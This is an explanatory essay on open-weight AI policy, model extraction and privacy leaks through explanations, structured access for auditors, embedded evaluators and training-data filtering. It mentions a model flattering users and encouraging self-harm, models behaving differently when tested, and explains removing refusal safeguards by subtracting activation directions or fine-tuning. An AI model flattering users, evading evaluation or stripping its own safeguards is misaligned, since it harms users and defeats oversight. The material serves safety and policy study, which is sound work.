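The dispute became political in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models in general ability. Amid reports that American officials were considering barring companies from using Chinese open models, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla, signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and read the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions.

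The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. Their main reply is that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models so that they can find and fix weaknesses first. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few companies creates single points of failure. Much of the letter is about competition. The signatories argue that open models keep prices down and let a hospital or factory run a model on its own machines without depending on one supplier. A marginal-risk assessment leaves out these benefits, so even a proven increase in risk would not refute them.

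Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied in a statement on the company's website that he had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because the criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he considers open models potentially riskier than closed ones, since nobody can withdraw the weights and it is very difficult to add safeguards or monitor use. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for dangerous abilities before release.

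He disagreed most with the letter about defence. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and biology worries him most. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. The letter is somewhat more cautious than his summary of it, and says only that openness "may be" an important path to safety. But it discusses defence mainly in terms of cybersecurity and does not consider a field where defenders are so much slower than attackers.

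Even in cybersecurity, defenders can be slow. Software makers often publish the code of a fix before most users have installed it, which gives attackers a clue to the flaw. According to an October 2026 report listed by Epoch, GLM-5.3 used such clues to build working attacks on six Firefox releases before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. An attacker needs only the model, the money and one click from the victim. The software maker could respond by shortening the delay, but somebody has to organise that.

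Anthropic can also point to another way to help defenders. It gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of them, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available. In the invented example, these defenders would be the firms that patch faster with a closed model, with or without the open release, which makes the open release look worse. But Anthropic chose which defenders to trust with access. A small software project or a hospital in a country without such access might depend on an open model, and for them the letter's argument is stronger. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems.

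Controlling access to one company's model also does less to prevent misuse if a rival releases a similar one. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called GLM-5.3 a further step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking abilities, in a comment that TraeAI reproduces. If he is right, a developer that keeps its weights private can delay the spread but not prevent it. On the measurements so far, the delay is about four to seven months in cybersecurity. That could be enough time to repair a lot of software if defenders have access to the closed model in the meantime, but not nearly enough for the kind of pandemic preparation Amodei has in mind.

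Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models and was considering going public when it published its report on GLM-5.3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics accused it of protecting its business from open competitors. On the other side, The State of AI, a small news site, notes that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if they all rent from five suppliers, and that Microsoft earns money from hosting both open and closed models. These interests are a reason to check each side's figures, but they do not explain every position. Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed models, yet they signed the letter a few days late, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Less than a month later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned that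 models like GLM-5.3 could significantly accelerate cyber threats.

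## How published explanations and interpretability findings can be exploited

A company that explains how its model works can give people something to exploit, even if it keeps the weights private. A loan applicant who knows how a lender calculates credit scores can try to raise hers without becoming a safer borrower. Someone who collects enough explanations may be able to copy the model or find out whose records were used to train it. Research on how neural networks work internally may also help people build stronger models or get around safeguards.

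### Gaming a published cut-off

Children tend to do better at school when their parents own more books. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical school that uses the number of books at home to choose its pupils. Once parents know this, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads, and the number no longer predicts how well their children will do. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim at it.

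Hardt and his co-authors describe the problem as a game. One player publishes a rule f, which accepts people (+1) or rejects them (−1). The other player, who has features x, can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and ends up with

f(y) − c(x, y)

A person receives 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so someone who would be rejected changes her features only if she can pass at a cost of less than 2. The first player wants to classify as many people as possible correctly according to their original features.

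Suppose the lender publishes its formula and its cut-off of 560. It also now gives 5 points for each savings account, because past borrowers with more accounts repaid more often. Getting the loan is worth $100 to an applicant, and opening an account costs her $20 in time and fees. The woman with two missed payments and six years at her address has no savings account, so she still scores 550. She opens two accounts for $40, which raises her score to 560, and gets the loan, though she is no more likely to repay it than before. Applicants gain from opening as many as four accounts if they need them to qualify, but a fifth would bring the cost to $100, the full value of the loan. Four accounts add 20 points, so anyone who scored at least 540 before opening accounts to gain points can get a loan.

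The lender can allow for this by publishing a cut-off of 580. Applicants with an honest score of 560 will buy the 20 points they need, and those with 555 won't, because they would have to spend $100. The lender gets exactly the borrowers it wanted. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, a method of this kind can get arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any published rule could achieve. Their proof assumes that each set of features has a price and that people pay the difference to move to a more expensive set, as with books or savings accounts.

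Honest applicants bear part of the cost of the higher cut-off. Someone with a score of 560 now has to spend $80 on accounts she doesn't need. The method also requires the lender to know what applicants pay for an account. If an account costs one applicant only $10, he can buy nine and qualify with an honest score of 535. If it costs another $50, she will buy only one, and the lender will lose her as a customer unless her honest score is at least 575.

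When costs are less orderly, the lender may not be able to find a good rule. Hardt and colleagues show that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to rules that are only locally best, unless a standard assumption in computer science is false. These are worst-case results. On one real problem, detecting spam on a Brazilian social network, the original method was more accurate than a standard classifier once spammers did even a little gaming, although the researchers had only a rough idea of the spammers' costs.

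How easily people can game a published rule depends mostly on whether they can change its inputs. The rule list for predicting reoffending uses age, sex and past offences, which a defendant can hardly change before a hearing. If a lender dropped the points for savings accounts, it would lose a little information but prevent most of the gaming.

### Rules that reward real improvement

Some changes that people make to please a lender are real improvements. A borrower who learns that missed payments count against her may start paying on time, which is what the lender wants. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a published rule can lead people to choose this kind of effort over gaming.

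The main example is a teacher who sees only a test mark and a homework mark. In a simple version, an hour of study adds 2 points to both marks. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework mark alone. Cheating raises either mark faster than studying does, but the student cares about her final grade, so her choice depends on how the teacher weights the two marks.

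| Weight on the test | Gain from an hour of study | From cheating in the test | From copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Studying pays best whenever the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade. The reason is that to replace an hour of study, the student would need 2/3 of an hour of cheating and another 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 80 minutes in all. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, 40 minutes of cheating and copying would replace it, and no choice of weights could persuade her to study. In general, the teacher can succeed if

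(study's effect on test ÷ cheating's effect on test) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1

Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if some rule that rewards higher marks can bring about the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. A lender therefore doesn't need a complicated or secret formula to give borrowers good incentives. It may still struggle to find the most accurate formula that gives good incentives, because that search is hard in general. The theory assumes that the lender knows how effort affects each input and that people respond to the rule perfectly.

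A rule can also discourage behaviour that is good for people. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan cite, describes a child welfare risk assessment that counted a family's past use of public services such as food stamps. Families who know this may avoid asking for help in case it makes them look dangerous. Changing the rule would help them more than hiding it, since a hidden rule would still count their use of services against them without their knowledge.

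Neither team considers secrecy a dependable defence against gaming. Details leak, and outsiders can work out much of the system from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. It also leaves an honest borrower unsure what to improve. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people in this position, who only partly know the rule because it is proprietary or too complex.

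But Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good accuracy. The case for secrecy is strongest when people can easily change the predictive features, changing them improves nothing, and nobody gets enough attempts to learn the rule by trial and error. Pasquale's example of what security agents look for in a terrorist fits these conditions fairly well. Consumer credit is a poor fit because lenders make millions of decisions and many of the inputs, such as a record of paying on time, are hard to fake. Neither paper measures how much accuracy a real lender would lose by publishing its formula.

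### Explanations that reveal the model

Suppose the lender returns to its original formula, keeps it secret and explains each refusal. It tells the applicant that another missed payment would lower her score by 40 points and another year at her address would raise it by 5. She knows she scored 550 with two missed payments and six years at her address, so she can calculate the starting score, 550 + 80 − 30 = 600, which gives her the whole formula.

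Those two numbers are the gradient of the score, which is how much the score changes when each input changes slightly. Many saliency maps come from the same calculation. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that a single gradient reveals all the weights of any linear model. They also prove that gradients can be used to rebuild a common type of neural network with one hidden layer. Such a network behaves like a linear formula within each region of possible inputs, and at the border between two regions the gradient changes by the contribution of one hidden unit. Someone who finds enough of these borders can rebuild the network. With h hidden units, this takes roughly h × log h gradients, however many inputs the network has. Without explanations, it takes a number of queries at least on the order of h times the number of inputs.

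The team then copied working image classifiers by training new networks to match their outputs and gradients. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. For the same type of network trained on colour photographs, the figures were 100 and 10,000. For larger networks, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. They gave almost no advantage in one test where the copy had a different design from the original. As far as the paper indicates, nobody was selling such an explanation service at the time. All these networks are also tiny compared with a modern language model.

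Counterfactual explanations leak information about a model in a different way. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, she learns a point close to the border between approval and refusal. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a way to use counterfactuals' closeness to this border to make better copies of a model, and relates a copy's error to the number of counterfactuals used to make it. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of such attacks, cites one on census records in which the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. The attacker in that study already knew how each input was distributed in the population. The EU's highest court has suggested that explanations like these might satisfy a customer's right to information, so a lender could be giving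 out thousands of them.

A copy harms the company if a competitor uses it, and it lets people who want to game the score try out changes in private. But it would also help the consumer group, which could test it as often as it liked. The group would still have to confirm any fault on the real model, because a copy that agrees with that model 93% of the time may have faults of its own.

### Explanations that reveal the training data

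A model can also reveal facts about the people whose records were used to train it. If a clinic trains a model on its patients' records, anyone who can establish that a man's record was in the training data learns that he was a patient there. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether explanations make it easier to establish whose records were in the training data.

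Their method uses a side effect of training. As a model learns, it tends to move its borders between categories away from the training records, so that a small change to one of those records hardly affects the output. The numbers in a gradient explanation are then small and close together. The test counts a record as part of the training data if the variance of its explanation is below a threshold τ:

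Var(φ(x)) ≤ τ

Half of the records in each trial came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Inputs per record | Model's accuracy on training records | On new records | Did the attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
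| Photographs, 10 categories | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 24 | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack works only on a model that has memorised its training records, which makes it much more accurate on those records than on new ones. The models for diabetic patients and census incomes had hardly any gap between the two accuracy figures, and no attack on them beat guessing. The models for photographs had a large gap, but their gradients varied so much from picture to picture that the variance revealed little. A lender's model with two dozen inputs and plenty of training records is probably most like the census model.

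Shokri and colleagues found that, even where the attack worked, explanations did not add to what an attacker could get from the model's output probabilities and errors. Combining all three worked only as well as using the best one alone. Explanations are therefore most useful to an attacker when a service provides them but hides its probabilities.

Neither LIME nor SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, helped the attacker do better than guessing. However, the tests of LIME were small, and in those tests even plain gradients failed on the shopping data. Shokri and his co-authors suspect that these methods leak little because they query the model with unrealistic records, the same weakness that let Slack's team disguise a biased model. They consider this a flaw in the explanations, since an accurate explanation of a model that has memorised people's records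 should reflect that memorisation.

Some explanations show the user the training records that most influenced a decision. Researchers could use these explanations to reconstruct almost all of the training data in some cases. People with unusual records, including members of minorities, were at particular risk because unusual records have more influence on a model.

### What newer studies of leakage add

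Oksuz and colleagues argue that researchers should measure only the leakage that an explanation adds. They would subtract an attacker's success without the explanation from the same attacker's success with it, keeping background knowledge and the number of queries the same. Many studies fail to measure this marginal risk because they also improve the attack in other ways. In one comparison that largely avoided this problem, explanations raised the accuracy of copied image classifiers by up to 1.25 points for handwritten digits and up to 9.25 points for colour photographs.

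Their review also describes attacks that a company cannot stop by refusing to explain its model. An attacker can sometimes construct useful explanations from the model's ordinary outputs. Other attacks use an explanation that the company sent to someone else. For example, researchers have used another customer's SHAP values to infer some of the private facts she had submitted.

This can also happen with readable models. In the invented boosting-machine example, two missed payments contributed −0.9 to the applicant's total. If the lender publishes its curves and a stranger sees her explanation, he can look up −0.9 on the curve for missed payments and learn that she missed two. The lender therefore has to keep her explanation confidential even though the model is public.

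Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. For example, SmoothGrad made the attack on training data no better than guessing, but Milli and colleagues found that it made practically no difference to someone copying the model.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

The explanations so far concern one model and its decisions. Interpretability research can produce more general findings, and some of the researchers worry about what others will do with them. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out a network's internal computations, for instance by tracing circuits. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, discuss whether such findings could increase what AI systems can do faster than they help people make the systems safe. They say this depends on the work,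 above all on how much it helps safety compared with how much it helps people build more powerful models.

The worry about more powerful models has some basis. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which defends the field's usefulness, credits close study of the attention mechanism in language models with many fundamental improvements. The essay counts this as a success, and for most purposes it is one, but someone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly would count the same improvements against the research.

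*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argues for limiting publication, although its author supports the research. The essay proposes that researchers keep a finding private if it could significantly advance the most capable systems, and share it only within a network of people who have promised not to use it for that purpose. The author acknowledges that this would slow research down, and claims only that there is a trade-off to consider. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post also worried about publishing such findings, arguing that improving models seems easier than understanding them and attracts far more people and money. This commenter preferred invitation-only workshops to open publication.

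Another commenter on the same post doubted that interpretability deserves special caution. If researchers strongly suspect that a result will make models more powerful, they have a reason to hold it back whatever field it comes from, and a general suspicion of interpretability adds nothing. Developers who learn from this research may also build models that are easier to understand, although a developer could still combine well-understood parts into a system that nobody understands.

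A finding about how a model refuses requests could also show people how to stop it from refusing. People have already used a published interpretability finding to remove safeguards from open-weight models. The additional harm is hard to judge because anyone with the weights could often remove the safeguards by fine-tuning anyway. The finding matters more if it makes removal easier or preserves more of the model's ability. Outsiders normally cannot use such a method on a closed model because they cannot access the activations it alters.

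### When publication helps defenders

Computer security researchers have long argued about whether to publish findings that attackers could exploit. They usually publish the flaws they find in software after giving its maker time to repair them. AI researchers borrowed the practice and its vocabulary. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and people who released similar models argued that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that reasoning about software flaws applies to AI.

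Publishing a finding can help both attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge themselves or cannot use it, so those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they did not already know about the problem, if publication brings in more people to work on it, and if a practical remedy exists. Remedies differ greatly from field to field.

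| Published knowledge | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Write a patch, often within weeks, and send it to users automatically |
| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the locks, building by building |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Develop a vaccine, if one is possible |
| How to enrich uranium | Very little, because knowing how a centrifuge works does not help anyone build a shelter |
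| How to imitate a person's voice | Persuade people to stop trusting voices on the telephone |

The last row comes from a real fraud, in which criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive. Recognising people by voice is too useful a habit to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe think much misuse of AI will exploit social habits like this, which nobody can patch. Software that detects AI output may help, but attackers can adapt to it, and detecting fake voices might require monitoring everyone's calls. Large technology companies would have to mount many of the defences, and they employ enough researchers to discover the relevant facts without relying on publications. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security.

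They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same result. If everyone reasons this way, everything gets published, so researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. This challenges assessments of marginal risk, which treat knowledge as less worrying if it is about to appear elsewhere.

Their argument is theoretical and deliberately leaves out the other benefits of publishing research. They mention one of these, that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account. They also contrast AI with software at a time when patches seemed to fix vulnerabilities quickly and completely. Since then, GLM-5.3 has turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, so disclosure in software may now favour defenders less than it did in 2020.

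Interpretability findings differ in how easily the weaknesses they expose can be fixed. If a finding reveals a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can repair the flaw, so a warning before publication would help. A warning would do little for an open-weight model with the same weakness, because the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. A credit score that people have learned to game is easier to deal with, because the lender can announce a new formula.

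Laboratories have so far published a great deal of interpretability work, including the circuit-tracing code and autoencoders that outsiders now use. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that researchers can also publish a result without the code, data or trained network, much as OpenAI did with its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. Withholding more than that would make inspection harder, since outsiders could repeat Anthropic's auditing game only because the original study described its methods in enough detail.

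## Ways to allow inspection while limiting misuse

A company can let outsiders inspect a model without giving everyone a copy. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let researchers run experiments there, bring evaluators into its offices, or release the model in stages. It can also try to make a model safer to publish by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training. Governments can set conditions on these practices, though they have fewer options once the weights are public.

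### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, who had studied the release of GPT-2, proposed an approach called structured access in 2022. The developer keeps the model's weights and uses software and contracts to control who can do what with the model. Suppose the lender's language model is closed, but the lender agrees to let the consumer group study it. The group gets an account that shows output probabilities and lets it fine-tune a copy on the lender's servers. A fraudster gets at most an ordinary account, which the lender can close. He cannot train the safeguards away on his own computer or give copies of the model to others.

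OpenAI's platform for GPT-3 was an early example, but OpenAI built it for customers, who mostly need good answers. An inspector also needs to see how the model produces them. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what kinds of access outside researchers need, and recommended that developers offer them a research interface that gives deeper access than the commercial one.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes what auditors miss when they can only query a model. They can test only the inputs they think of, and they cannot examine parts of the model separately. Explanations computed from queries can also mislead them, as LIME and SHAP did when Slack's team disguised a biased model. Casper and his co-authors wanted auditors to have white-box access, so that they could search for failures more effectively, interpret the network, and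 fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted "outside-the-box" access to code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The journalists in Rotterdam had some of this outside-the-box access, and they found in the code a check for bias that the city had never used.

The AuditBench results complicate the case for white-box access. The most successful tools needed control over the raw text going into the model but did not read its activations, and a company could grant that control without exposing the activations. White-box access may matter more when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, call for evaluations that still work in such cases and for secure access so that independent third parties can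 run them.

Structured access fails when a company does not want scrutiny. The company chooses the researchers, sets the terms and can close a critic's account. The consumer group also has to trust that the model on the research server is the one that reads applicants' letters. A law could limit the company's control over access, much as the EU's highest court requires companies to show an authority a disputed scoring method even when they call it a trade secret.

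### Running experiments on weights that stay elsewhere

Researchers can work on a model's internals without holding its weights. NNsight, a free programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service based at Northeastern University, let them do so on somebody else's machines. If such a service hosted the lender's model, the consumer group could test its career-break direction this way.

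1. A researcher writes a short program with NNsight. It names the model, the letter to read, the layer to change and the results to keep.
2. NNsight turns the program into a list of operations and sends the list to the service, instead of running it on her computer.
3. The service runs the model on the letter, subtracts the career-break direction from the activations at the chosen layer, and lets the remaining layers run.
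4. It sends back only the results she asked for, such as the new probability of "refuse".

NDIF hosts open-weight models, so it mainly saves researchers the cost of hardware. But the method would work just as well for a closed model, and a company could offer a similar service without releasing the weights.

Such a company would have to limit what researchers take away. Much of a language model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W:

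y = Wx

If a step in the model computes y = Wx and x contains 4,000 numbers, someone who can read x and y for 4,000 sufficiently different tokens can solve for every weight in W. Ten pages of text contain about that many tokens, and much the same text would work for other steps of this kind. The service could return summaries, such as the accuracy of a probe, instead of raw activations, but honest researchers would then learn less too.

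Control over the activations is also risky, because a researcher who can subtract a career-break direction may be able to subtract the direction that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and then read its answers. The company would therefore need to know who the researchers are, keep a record of their experiments and perhaps filter the results. It could stop any experiment that looked suspicious.

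### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Experiments on a model do not show whether its developer ignored a warning or hid an incident. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same and give the evaluators access like an employee's.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious people and some, such as details of its training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators therefore study the information in private and publish their evidence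 and conclusions.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, citing Reuters, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, which may make it hard for METR to check a technical account of how Claude works internally. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

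METR has the highest of three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Their findings without approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions and they can challenge these publicly |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at level 2 |

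SecureBio, which helped test gpt-oss, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs rejects the comparison, arguing that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Krell offers no figures, but he is surely right that six people can read only a small part of what such a company produces. Bank examiners also have more authority than METR, which is there at Anthropic's invitation, because a bank cannot send them away.

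The companies also choose their own evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing their trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks, according to a source cited by NDTV.

Another of Anthropic's evaluators, Faculty, belongs to the consultancy Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could lose business by writing a harsh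 report.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Goodfire and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers them credible partners but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which six technology companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

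METR comes close to what Bovens calls a forum, since it can question Anthropic and publish a judgement. Any consequences depend on whether regulators, customers or the public act on its reports. METR also examines only a developer's risks, incidents and practices, so a consumer group that wants to know how a lender treats career breaks still needs its own access.

### Staged release

A developer that plans to publish its weights can first give limited access and watch for misuse. OpenAI released increasingly large versions of GPT-2 during 2019 and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then other people had built similar models.

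Monitoring a model after release is useful only while the developer can still respond to problems. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

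Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages, starting with selected security firms. It then gave more people access, including through an online service, before publishing the weights, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

Delaying the release of a model's weights by a few weeks does little to hinder inspectors or patient criminals. A criminal who expects to have the weights soon has no reason to test his plans on a service that the company monitors, so a lack of observed misuse in the first stage is weak evidence that people will not misuse the published model. The delay helps defenders more, provided they get the model first.

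Some technical methods, such as split deployment, might let a developer share part of a model for longer. The user's device runs some layers of the network, and the developer's server runs the rest. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and that researchers do not understand well how the difficulty grows with the size of the model and of the hidden part. The device and server also have to exchange data repeatedly as the model generates text, which slows it down.

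A developer could also tie a model to approved hardware, or publish it in an encrypted form that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current encryption methods of this kind can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but the larger gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Once the weights are public, the only safeguards that still work are those that users cannot easily remove. Anyone who runs the model can switch off a separate program that blocks harmful requests. Developers can also train the model itself to refuse such requests or to "unlearn" a subject. According to Casper and colleagues, hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The most resistant methods have lasted several hundred steps in independent tests.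 Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored supposedly unlearned knowledge.

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and others including Casper and EleutherAI's Stella Biderman, did this for knowledge relevant to biological weapons by filtering the training text in stages. A fast check let most documents through, and only suspicious ones went to a slower classifier. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. An attacker had to teach the resulting models the subject from scratch, and the models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

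O'Brien and Casper also led the review of open problems that reports these figures, so its account of their study is not independent. But Tse and colleagues cite several teams whose filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, without losing performance on unrelated tasks.

Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data works well with inspection, because outsiders can still have the weights, the code and the remaining data. The developer would have to keep the removed documents private, because even a list of them would guide people to dangerous material, as the links in LAION-5B did.

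The method has serious limits, which Casper and colleagues set out.

- The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents.
- The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answers. Models can increasingly search the web for such material themselves. An ignorant model may be worse at this than a knowledgeable one, as people are, but researchers had apparently not tested it on large models.
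- Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. When OpenAI's researchers tried a version of it on gpt-oss, it was ineffective.
- Thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker also needs suitable text to train on, and it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

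It is also unclear whether filtering can help with hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The most alarming results for open models so far are GLM-5.3's hacking results.

Filtering accounts for three of the 16 open problems in the review.

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Which kinds of harm filtering prevents; how to do it for many languages and very large data sets; which texts produce which abilities |
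| Training | How to make unlearning last; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information that it looks up |
| Testing | How to build common tests for altered models; which alterations to include in a worst case; which attacks and defences are worth trying; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to protect the hidden part of a split model; how to make split models cheaper and faster; whether locked hardware or encryption is practical |
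| Tracking models after release | How to mark a model so that others can recognise it; how to tell which model it descends from; how to prove the way somebody trained it |

One idea is to change a model's beliefs by teaching it false instructions for dangerous procedures. Inspectors would need to know about this, or they would see the model give wrong answers for no visible reason.

The problems with testing affect all the others, because developers cannot reliably improve a safeguard if they cannot measure its strength. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm. Without such tests, other developers have little reason to prefer a durable safeguard to one that only looks good.

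### How Concordia AI and Z.ai would decide on a release

Tse and colleagues propose that developers consider four dimensions of risk when deciding whether to make a powerful model public.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment (E) | Where people run the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, and the developer cannot watch |
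| Threat source (T) | Who or what might cause harm | Every kind of user gets the model at once |
| Enabling capability (C) | What the model can do without its safeguards | The developer must count whatever a well-funded team could get out of it by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience (R) | How well a society can withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders get the model too |

A release crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Deciding whether it does requires judgement, because the dimensions have no units or fixed weights. Publication raises E and T, so an ability that is acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one.

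The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Once a professional team removes the safeguards and shares the modified model, ordinary users need only download it. The framework therefore calls for worst-case tests like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

R allows the answer to change over time. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. A country whose hospitals install patches within days might withstand the release, while one whose hospitals take months might not. But the weights would reach both countries on the same day, so the developer would still have to decide which country's resilience to base the decision on.

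The assessment puts each model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if the risk is acceptable even from altered versions. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. The developer should also periodically review the cumulative risk of successive releases. If a published model later proves to be in the red zone, the framework includes only measures by others, such as the sites that host models.

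Z.ai regularly publishes the kind of models the framework covers, so it has an interest in rules that permit them. Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but it ended with the full weights online, and Anthropic's researchers easily got past the safeguards. The four dimensions produce no score, so an outsider cannot use them to tell whether GLM-5.3 belonged in the yellow zone or the red one.

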